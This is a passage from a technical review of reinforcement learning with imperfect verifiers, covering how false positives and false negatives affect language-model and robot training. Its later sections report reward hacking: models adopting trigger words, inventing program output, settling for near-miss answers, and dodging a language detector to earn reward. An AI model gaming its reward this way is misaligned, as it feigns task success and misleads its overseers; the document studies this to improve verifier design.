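Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. This holds only if the learner gets some answers right to begin with. If b is exactly 1, the learner never samples a right answer to reinforce, so the equation gives no change.

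Real models have several ways to be right and many ways to be wrong. In the fuller version of the analysis, the direction of learning still depends only on J, but the speed also depends on how concentrated probability is among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The right method that was most common at the start displaces the other right methods, while probability spreads out evenly across the wrong answers, which slows their decline.

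As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues say that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equation implies a longer delay, because noise also affects σ. With the example verifier, where J is 0.5, cutting wrong answers from 80% to 10% takes about 2.3 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, and cutting them from 80% to 1% takes about 4.5 times as many. A perfect verifier's σ shrinks as wrong answers disappear, and dividing by a smaller σ strengthens the remaining signal. The noisy verifier keeps rejecting some right answers, so its σ never falls below 0.43. When the clean run reaches 99% accuracy, the noisy run is at about 92%. If both runs stopped there, the noisy run's slower learning would look like a lower limit on its accuracy.

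### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. They took the true verdicts from unit tests and reversed some at random, one answer at a time, to produce each combination of error rates. They sampled eight programs per problem, applied no KL penalty, trained for 1,410 updates and ran each condition five times.

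Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. Training on clean verdicts raised this to 20.8%. At J = 0.7 it reached 18.6%, and at J = 0.3 it reached 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on the mix of false positives and false negatives. At J = 0 it ended at 13.4%, almost where it began. At J = −0.1, where the verifier accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones, it fell to 0.16%.

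Learning clearly changes direction at J = 0. The equation predicts that a J of −0.1 should move the policy at most a third as fast as a J of 0.3, but the fall at −0.1 is much faster than that. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a model that is getting worse writes longer answers, and the training software gives a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit. This would add false negatives and push the real J below its nominal value.

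The experiment offers much weaker support for "rate, not fate". After 1,410 updates, accuracy still increased with J. Runs with lower J could have been improving more slowly towards the same final accuracy, or towards a lower one. Rad and colleagues take no position on the final level.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the gap with more computation. It trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and increased the number of answers sampled per question. The extra samples gave sharply diminishing returns, and the accuracy gap persisted. This is evidence against the hope that more computation can replace a good verifier. It tests the equation less directly, because the equation doesn't include the number of answers per question. Sampling more answers makes each update less noisy, but the average update stays about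 the same size, so with a fixed number of updates, the equation also predicts a lasting gap.

In a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi report that random errors in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments mostly delayed learning without changing where it ended. The exception was one model, which finished with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

### How a KL penalty lowers the end point

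"Rate, not fate" assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. With a KL penalty, random errors do change the optimum. A success earns J more than a failure on average, so the exponential tilt multiplies the starting policy's odds of success by exp(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a policy starts with a 20% success rate and 1/β is 5. The optimal policy succeeds 97% of the time with a perfect reward, but only 65% with J = 0.4, however long training continues. The noise has the same effect as a heavier penalty, so multiplying β by J restores the original optimum.

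GRPO's division by σ makes the formula more complicated but doesn't change the conclusion. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty and a positive J, the success rate settles above its starting value but strictly below the noise-free level. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of intermediate equilibrium.

The difference can be tiny even when the inequality is strict. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty of β = 0.01, and most of their experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ, so the plain tilt applies. In their noisiest condition J was 0.1, so the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A question that the model at first answers correctly 1% of the time would end at 99.6%. The penalty alone would lower the final success rate on such a question by less than half a percentage point.

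The measured losses were far larger. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% accuracy with clean rewards, 59.8% with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20%, and 35.0% with rates of 40% and 50%. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 74.3% to 69.4% and 48.4% under the same two noise conditions. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were less consistent. At rates of 30% and 40%, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points.

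If the penalty can't explain losses of this size, the limited training and the way the algorithm handled noisy updates are more likely causes. Each run lasted ten passes through the data. The researchers had also removed *clipping*, a standard limit on how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability. In a separate 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping raised accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points. Gupta and Joshi therefore suspect that part of the measured loss comes from the training set-up. The test had no noise-free run for comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss from noise clipping removed.

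### Flipping single answers or whole questions

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result on the other side. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that every right answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of problems flipped (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training collapsed.

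Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested both kinds and found the opposite. They trained models on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed the test results for a random 10% of individual answers in one condition, and for all answers to a question together, with 10% probability, in another.

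The table compares several of these experiments. The scores from Plesner and colleagues are the average percentage of unit tests passed at the final checkpoint, adjusted for formatting errors. The other scores are percentages of problems solved, and those from Lv and colleagues are peak values.

| Experiment | What one flip reverses | J | Clean rewards | Flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | One answer | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
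| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | One answer | 0.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | One answer | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues, GLM4 9B | One answer | 0.8 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | All answers to a question | 0.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues, GLM4 9B | All answers to a question | 0.8 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | All answers to a question | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |

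In further runs with Qwen3 8B, Plesner and colleagues found average losses below 1 point when they flipped up to 20% of questions, and about 2 points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The single-answer conditions had only one or two runs each.

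The expected reward is the same for both kinds of flip, so the difference must come from how the errors are distributed within a group. When a flip reverses every reward in a group, it changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times its value without flips. At a 10% flip rate, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size, at least before clipping.

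Flipping the reward for a single answer can change the ranking within a group. If all eight answers to an easy question are right, clean rewards give each a 1, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all eight rewards are flipped to 0. But if only one is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, so the model learns to avoid a right answer. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of all-correct groups contain at least one flip. These errors cancel out over many groups, because every answer is equally likely to be flipped. But each one still moves the network in an arbitrary direction, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves. This may be why single-answer flips leave a model at a lower plateau, although none of these experiments isolates the cause.

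Whole-question flips are also mild because they don't last. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a problem reversed on one pass was usually scored correctly on the next. Lv and colleagues plotted 150 training steps with a batch size of 128, enough to cover at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so few questions could have come up twice. A verifier that always reversed the same 10% of questions would be making a systematic error. Its J would be −1 on those questions, and the policy could learn the wrong answers to them, even though the overall J would still be 0.8.

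The 72% figure also needs caution because much of the improvement may not depend on correct verdicts. Lv and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward that counted phrases such as "First, I need to" and never checked the answer. The model peaked at 70.21% before its answers outgrew the length limit. They conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning ability the model already has. If the model can reach 70.21% without any checking, correct verdicts add about 5.6 points, and flipping the verdicts on 40% of the questions removed 3.8 of those points. The Python experiments have a similar complication, because Plesner and colleagues penalized answers without a properly marked block of code and never flipped that penalty. Their models could therefore learn the format even from useless verdicts.

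Llama-3.1-8B is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory. Lv and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. They attribute this to weak reasoning ability, and the model also did much worse than the Qwen models with clean rewards. The training algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), may also have contributed. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average. If a model answers a flipped question wrongly four times, PPO can reinforce all four answers, whereas under GRPO the model would learn nothing from them because their rewards are equal. If the model is almost always wrong and PPO predicts a reward of 0.3, wrong answers get an advantage of 0.7 on the 30% of questions that are flipped and −0.3 on the rest. These advantages average zero, but the individual updates are large,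 and there are few right answers to give them a useful direction. The equation of Rad and colleagues describes only the average update, so even with a positive J, a weak model can collapse before the average update improves it.

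## Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Youden's J weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. But several experiments have found false positives more harmful, and the reasons have as much to do with how often a policy succeeds as with the errors themselves.

Lin, Baweja and Held argue in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that false positives are worse for robots. A false positive rewards the agent for reaching a state that is not the goal, so the agent keeps returning to it. A false negative does less harm if some other real success still earns a reward, because the agent can learn to reach that one instead, though perhaps more slowly. For example, a drawer detector that misses every opening in which the gripper hides the handle does little damage if the arm sometimes moves aside.

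One experiment compared the two errors using a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a given point. The arm learned with DDPG and *goal relabelling*, which replays an attempt as if the place the arm reached had been its goal, so even a miss supplies an example of success. Some runs turned negative rewards into positive ones (false positives) with a fixed probability, and others did the reverse (false negatives). The arm still learned at very high false-negative rates, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

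This supports their conclusion more than their argument, because the flips were random errors, which create no false goal for the arm to return to. The large number of false positives is the more likely cause.

### How many of the rewards are wrong

Suppose 1% of 1,000 rollouts succeed. A detector with a 20% false-positive rate and no false negatives rewards all 10 successes and 198 of the 990 failures, so fewer than 5% of its rewards are correct. A detector with a 20% false-negative rate and no false positives rewards 8 of the successes and no failures.

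Both detectors have a J of 0.8, but they add different amounts of noise to the reward. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time, with a difference in average reward of twice its standard error, takes about 1,200 rollouts from each policy with the true reward. It takes about 1,500 with the detector that has false negatives and about 21,000 with the one that has false positives.

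False positives are so harmful here only because successes are rare. For policies that succeed 98% and 99% of the time, the two figures swap, and the detector with false negatives needs 21,000. Failures are the rare events in that case, and a detector that wrongly rejects a fifth of the successes reports far more false failures than real ones.

Rad and colleagues tested two verifiers in their Python experiment, each with a J of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% with the verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no incorrect ones. It reached 14.6% with the verifier that accepted every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8% with clean verdicts.

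Their formula for the advantage gap, J/σ, predicts this order. At the model's initial success rate of 12.8%, right answers get an average advantage 1.56 higher than wrong ones under the false negatives, but only 0.68 higher under the false positives. The order reverses once the model gets more than half its answers right. The same theory predicts that, in the long run, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and only to 1/t if it sometimes does. Rad and colleagues cite these rates in support of their experimental result, but the rates eventually favour the verifier with false positives, and a model that fails about four problems in five is still far from that stage.

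In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fixed the total share of wrong verdicts instead of J. They trained a small language model on synthetic arithmetic, and its final accuracy rose as they shifted the errors from false positives to false negatives. This comparison increasingly disadvantages false positives as the model improves, because the same number of false positives falls on fewer wrong answers. Suppose 90% of answers are right and 5% of all verdicts are wrong. If every error is a false positive, the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers and J is 0.5. If every error is a false negative, it rejects about 6% of the right answers and J is 0.94.

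They also corrected errors in a real reward, which counts the model's most common answer to a question as correct. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting all the false negatives during training raised it to 74.8%, while correcting a random 30% of the false positives raised it to 75.4%. This is again partly due to the number of errors of each type. When the most common answer is wrong, it appears at least as often as the right one, so these questions produce at least as many false positives as false negatives.

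Correcting all the false positives gave 96.0%, even though the false negatives remained. When the most common answer to a question was wrong, no answer to that question earned a reward, and the model learned from the other questions. Lin, Baweja and Held expected false negatives to be tolerable in this situation.

### A reward that never accepts a failure

Lin and colleagues took their argument to its extreme with an *indicator reward*, which is positive only when the camera image matches the goal image exactly. This reward has no false positives, but on its own it would reject practically every success, because two camera images are never identical. Goal relabelling solves this by treating the image the arm reached as the goal during training. The image always matches itself, so the reward is positive.

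A false negative can make the agent's route longer than necessary, but only by a limited amount. Let t₁ be the number of steps needed to reach the nearest acceptable state, and d the largest number of steps between any two acceptable states. An agent that aims for the exact goal could always go to the nearest acceptable state first and continue from there, so its best route takes at most t₁ + d steps, which is (t₁ + d)/t₁ times as many as necessary. If the nearest acceptable state is 20 steps away and d is 4, the agent needs at most 24 steps. False positives have no such limit, because the agent may settle in the wrong state and never reach the goal.

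The bound describes a policy that has finished learning, but Lin and colleagues had to limit the effect of false negatives during training. They relabelled 45% of the replayed steps with a positive reward and discarded steps whose negative reward was probably wrong. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.98, staying at the goal is worth 50, and a step that has yet to reach it is worth at most 48. They therefore treated a negative reward as a mistake if the agent estimated the step's value at above 49. Without this filter, the agent failed to learn their hardest task, and on a real arm, training without either measure diverged.

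In the hardest task, a simulated arm had three pushes to bring a rope into the shape shown in a goal image. Lin and colleagues compared the indicator reward with one computed from the rope's true position and with three based on learned image embeddings. Only the true-position and indicator rewards led to reasonable accuracy. According to Lin and colleagues, the other agents exploited states that scored well without achieving the goal. The rope's final distance from its target is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly. Each experiment also used only two random seeds.

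### When a faulty reward is worse than none

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a learned reward helps at all. They used three games in which success is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game; a Minigrid task that requires touching objects in a set order; and Crafter, a survival game. Each agent received written instructions, and a vision-language model added a reward for behaviour similar to the current instruction. They compared this reward with the game's own reward and with an exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations.

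They also designed a stricter reward, *BiMI*, short for Binary Mutual Information. It pays once per instruction, and only when the similarity s passes a threshold q calibrated on behaviour that matches its instruction:

reward = max(1[s ≥ q] − p, 0).

The bracket is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The deduction p is the instruction's share of all detections under the previous version of the policy, so the reward is smaller for an instruction that the model detects everywhere. The scores in the table combine the success rates on each game's subtasks and are for the simpler of the two similarity models that Huang and colleagues tested.

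| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the similarity reward did worse than no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even received it for falling off cliffs. BiMI helped a great deal in Minigrid, but combined with the exploration bonus it barely beat the bonus alone. The combination was clearly the best choice only in Montezuma's Revenge. Crafter is poor evidence about false positives, because the fixed list of instructions hindered the agent. For example, it included nothing about how to respond to a zombie attack. BiMI's deduction also penalised actions that the agent has to repeat to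 survive, such as drinking.

Huang and colleagues got cleaner evidence by simulating the reward model, using the agent's position read directly from Montezuma's Revenge. They trained agents to get through three rooms and measured the share of training episodes in which the agents reached the exit. The share was 0.550 with a different exploration bonus and no instruction rewards. Adding perfect instruction rewards raised it to 0.608. Using a version that gave small rewards for coming near each target instead lowered it to 0.183. Rewarding instructions followed in any order lowered it to 0.051, because agents followed the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first collecting the key. These are averages over five runs that varied widely.

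Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since an instruction reward that misses every success is the same as having none. That is fair, but the result depends on the bonus. Without the bonus, an agent with perfect instruction rewards learned to reach the exit every time, while an agent with no instruction rewards never reached it. No error is worse than missing every success when the agent has no other guidance.

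A separate test compared removing a percentage of the true subgoal rewards with giving one-off rewards, a tenth as large, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage. But a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals, so equal percentages meant many more false positives than false negatives.

In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the instruction reward as an estimate of each state's value. The error bound they adapt depends on underestimates in the states the best policy visits and overestimates in the states the agent visits. Since the agent seeks out states it overestimates, one such error can lead it to others. If the estimates are suitably pessimistic throughout, the overestimation term disappears and the bound is finite. With even one overestimate, they could derive no general limit on the error, though they did not prove that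 the error is large.

### When missed successes stop learning

False negatives do little harm only while the agent still gets credit for some successes. Plesner and colleagues mention a checker that compares strings and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/6e². If the model sometimes writes the accepted form, training can make that form more common. But if the checker rejects every right answer the model gives to a class of problems, right and wrong answers both earn 0, and the model learns nothing about that class. The checker's overall J could still be high, since the average includes the classes it scores correctly.

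A strict detector hurts a policy most when the policy rarely succeeds. A drawer detector that never accepts a failure but recognises only 5% of successes would have 100% precision. With that detector, a policy that succeeds in 2% of rollouts would earn an average of one reward per 1,000 attempts, and 88% of the 126-rollout batches in the drawer study would contain no reward. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that false negatives reduce how much a language model learns from each GRPO update. But it compares them with clean rewards, so it doesn't show whether they are worse than false positives.

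Missed successes can also become more common as the agent improves. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and its output is the reward. This works at first because only the expert succeeds. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a skilled agent's successes still enter the training data as negative examples. The network then has to rely on irrelevant details of the demonstrations, and the reward for a real success can fall as low as the reward for a failure.

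### Precision or J

Building a detector means trading one error against the other, and researchers disagree about what to maximise. *OS-Themis* (2026), which develops a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces, recommends maximising precision while keeping recall (the true-positive rate) high enough for steady learning. It favours accepting a small loss of recall in exchange for a larger reduction in false positives. If the false-positive rate falls by more percentage points than recall does, J rises too, so the change is an improvement by both criteria. The criteria conflict when recall falls by more than the false-positive rate, as in this example.

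| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Precision at a 2% success rate | 27% | 75% |
| Rollouts per policy to tell 2% success from 4% | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Rollouts per policy to tell 50% success from 52% | 6,900 | 29,000 |

If the errors are random, the lenient detector is the better choice. Both detectors rank policies correctly, but the lenient one needs fewer rollouts to do so, especially once the policy is competent. If the errors are fixed, so that the same behaviour always gets the same verdict, precision matters more. Strong optimisation under a KL penalty then approaches the filtered model, which keeps the accepted rollouts in their original proportions. The filtered model's success rate equals the detector's precision on the starting policy, which is 27% for the lenient detector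 and 75% for the strict one.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies the J criterion to programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Such a test suite still has a positive J, so by the theory of Rad and colleagues wrong answers should not take over. This application calls for caution because a test suite's mistakes are usually consistent, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time the model writes it.

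Experiments have not separated the effects of precision and recall well enough to show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. *JURY-RL* (2026) used a formal proof system to check a language model's answers. Allowing more attempts at each check raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85%. Final accuracy hardly changed, which the paper attributes to the high precision. The comparison cannot test that explanation because it has no low-precision condition. It is evidence that raising recall above 30% made little difference in that system.

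Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704. The judges differed in accuracy and precision, and Plesner and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the two with their data.

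*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives the most direct advice, which is to err towards rejection when a verifier must err one way or the other. In its training experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit verifiers that accepted too much, while verifiers that rejected too much only weakened the learning signal. However, several of the conditions were run only once.

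## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger the false positives?

Real verifiers usually make systematic errors, not random ones. For example, a unit test misses a particular bug, or a judge favours a particular style. A model that produces more of that bug or style earns more reward without getting better at the task.

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Patterned errors that the model cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage. Controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this.

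### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always compute the true reward. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four answers to each. Because the questions were new, the 256 answers used for training were also a fair test of the current model. The researchers tracked the *oracle reward*, the average score from an exact checker, and the *verifier reward*, the average score from the faulty verifier used in training.

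They planted these errors in separate runs:

- Random errors reversed 20% or 50% of the verdicts on wrong answers, or on right ones.
- A tolerance for near-misses accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one, or within 100%.
- A trigger word, either "Certainly" or "python", made the verifier accept any output that contained it.
- A format rule rejected right answers that contained a common LaTeX marker, or those that lacked it.
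- A language rule rejected right answers written in English.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were right on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
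| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts errors of up to 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts errors of up to 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives as a delay, in which the oracle reward lags behind the clean run but ends at a similar level. This is accurate for Qwen but understates the effect on OLMo, which ended 9 and 13.5 points short of the clean run in two of the false-negative conditions in the table.

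The tolerance for near-misses produced a plateau. The right answer to the example above is 79.637, so a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The rule never changed, but the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 because the models' remaining mistakes were almost all near-misses. After that, the reward gave the models little to learn from. If each answer has a 99% chance of acceptance, only about 4% of groups of four contain a rejected answer, and the advantages are zero in all the others. Even that 4% only pushes the models to get within the tolerance, because exact answers and near-misses earn the same reward. The models still ended up much better than they started, since getting close to the answer requires doing most of the arithmetic correctly.

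The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. Qwen's accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. With "python", the models wrote what looked like a program and then invented its output, because they couldn't run it. Qwen's accuracy ended at 0.6%, far below where it was before training. In both cases the models learned a whole style of answer to go with the word, instead of adding the word to their usual answer.

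The theory of random errors does not cover this collapse. Both trigger-word verifiers accept every right answer, so Youden's J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot fall below 0. Rad and colleagues predict collapse only when J is negative. Their equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, but here a model could switch to a kind of wrong answer that always earned one.

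Models that plateau can also differ in how much of their problem-solving ability they keep. With "Certainly", Qwen got at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, almost the same as the 91.0% with clean rewards. It could still solve these problems, but less reliably. OLMo, trained with the 10% tolerance, did this on only 70.4% of questions, down from 75.8% before training.

The split between delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The starting model made more difference. A version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. But accepting near-misses, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could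 already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to encourage improvement.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word stalls training and another ruins it, Egashira and colleagues measure how the outputs that contain a trigger compare with the rest. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger t is

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the outputs yᵢ in Sₜ,

where Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage an output would receive from an exact checker. Suppose two of four answers to a question are right. Their true advantages are 1 each, and those of the wrong answers are −1 each. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, the value is −0.33.

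The researchers sampled 9,216 answers from OLMo before training and picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
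| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether they were common or rare. For example, "to the result" appears in sentences such as "add 740.756 to the result", so a model that uses it more often is still doing the sum. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage did the most damage when they were common. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it kept repeating the prompt without answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to disappear, and training then went almost as well as with a clean verifier.

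Egashira and colleagues explain that last result by saying that the oracle reward doesn't reinforce such phrases, but the models never received the oracle reward. The faulty verifier gave full reward to every output with the phrase, so reward alone should have made the phrase spread. More likely, it didn't spread because it was competing with right answers, which also earned full reward and were more common.

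Competition also helps explain why a less reliable trigger does less harm. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and settled below the level it reached with a clean verifier. This matches the exponential tilt, under which accepted failures that score slightly less than successes become more common at first and then less common. When the word earned a reward half the time, the models didn't exploit it and trained only slightly slower than with a clean verifier.

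Some triggers are also hard to produce reliably. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that accepted any output whose length fell within a set range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and learning was only delayed. Ranges near 300 tokens did more harm because the models settle on about that length anyway.

### When accepted errors gain on right answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out a condition for accepted errors to win this competition. They divide answers into right answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters makes the group more common fastest. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right answer and training follows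 the exact gradient, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so it reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are.

For the simplified learner that Sinha and colleagues studied, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, which again gives their result that accepted errors gain on right answers only if they already outnumber them. This fits "let me verify", which initially appeared in 5.9% of OLMo's outputs, when about 16% were right. It does not fit "reason step by", which initially appeared in 12.8% of outputs, because accepted errors took over even though they started in the minority.

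Real networks use the same parameters for every kind of answer, which can lower the threshold. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple choice problem with a policy that shared parameters like this. When wrong answers initially made up 10% of accepted answers, accuracy rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also tested a small language model on a task that required it to replace every digit in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits included mistakes. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The result gives little evidence about how easily a model would discover such a shortcut, because the researchers had first trained the model on equal numbers of right answers and wrong answers that the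 verifier accepts.

Sharing parameters between questions may matter as much as sharing them between kinds of answer. "Reason step by" earned a reward on every question, while the right number was different each time. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so its overall error rate was constant. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

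Before training, an average of 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% and true accuracy at 84.0%. Accepting an answer on one problem makes the policy more likely to give that answer on the others, and rejecting it makes the policy less likely to do so. Li and colleagues confirmed that this was the cause by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems with the same accepted wrong answer no longer mattered.

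Whether an error grows also depends on the size of the updates. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs, and the median run ended at 11%, slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points when all the problems had the same accepted error, but still fell when they had different accepted errors. At even higher rates, errors accepted on only one problem also grew.

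### Why a stricter tolerance did more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the false-positive rate still rose to nearly 1, and the policy's accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo.

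They argue that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers land up to 4 away from its target, equally often on either side. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, a model that targets 100 always earns the reward. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, that model loses the reward whenever its answer falls below 100, and it would do better to target 105. The two-sided verifier doesn't reward precision, but the one-sided verifier does more harm because it rewards overestimating. An error rate measured before training would still rank the one-sided verifier as better, because it accepts fewer wrong answers.

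### How models escaped the false negatives

The language rule was the harshest test of false negatives. The verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all of them were. Qwen got around the rule by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by adding repeated English words to its answers, which confused the verifier's language detector. The false-negative rate then dropped quickly, and accuracy followed its usual curve after a delay.

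Learning to avoid false negatives doesn't harm accuracy, because it raises the reward only when the answer is right. A right answer in English earned 0, as did a wrong answer in any language, so the model could raise its reward only by getting the sum right in another language. Training raised J, the verifier's quality, from near 0 as the model learned to avoid the false negatives, but lowered it to near 0 in the near-miss case as the model learned to produce near-misses.

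Designers care about more than accuracy. For example, few people who ask a question in English want the answer in Chinese. The policy also can't escape when a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

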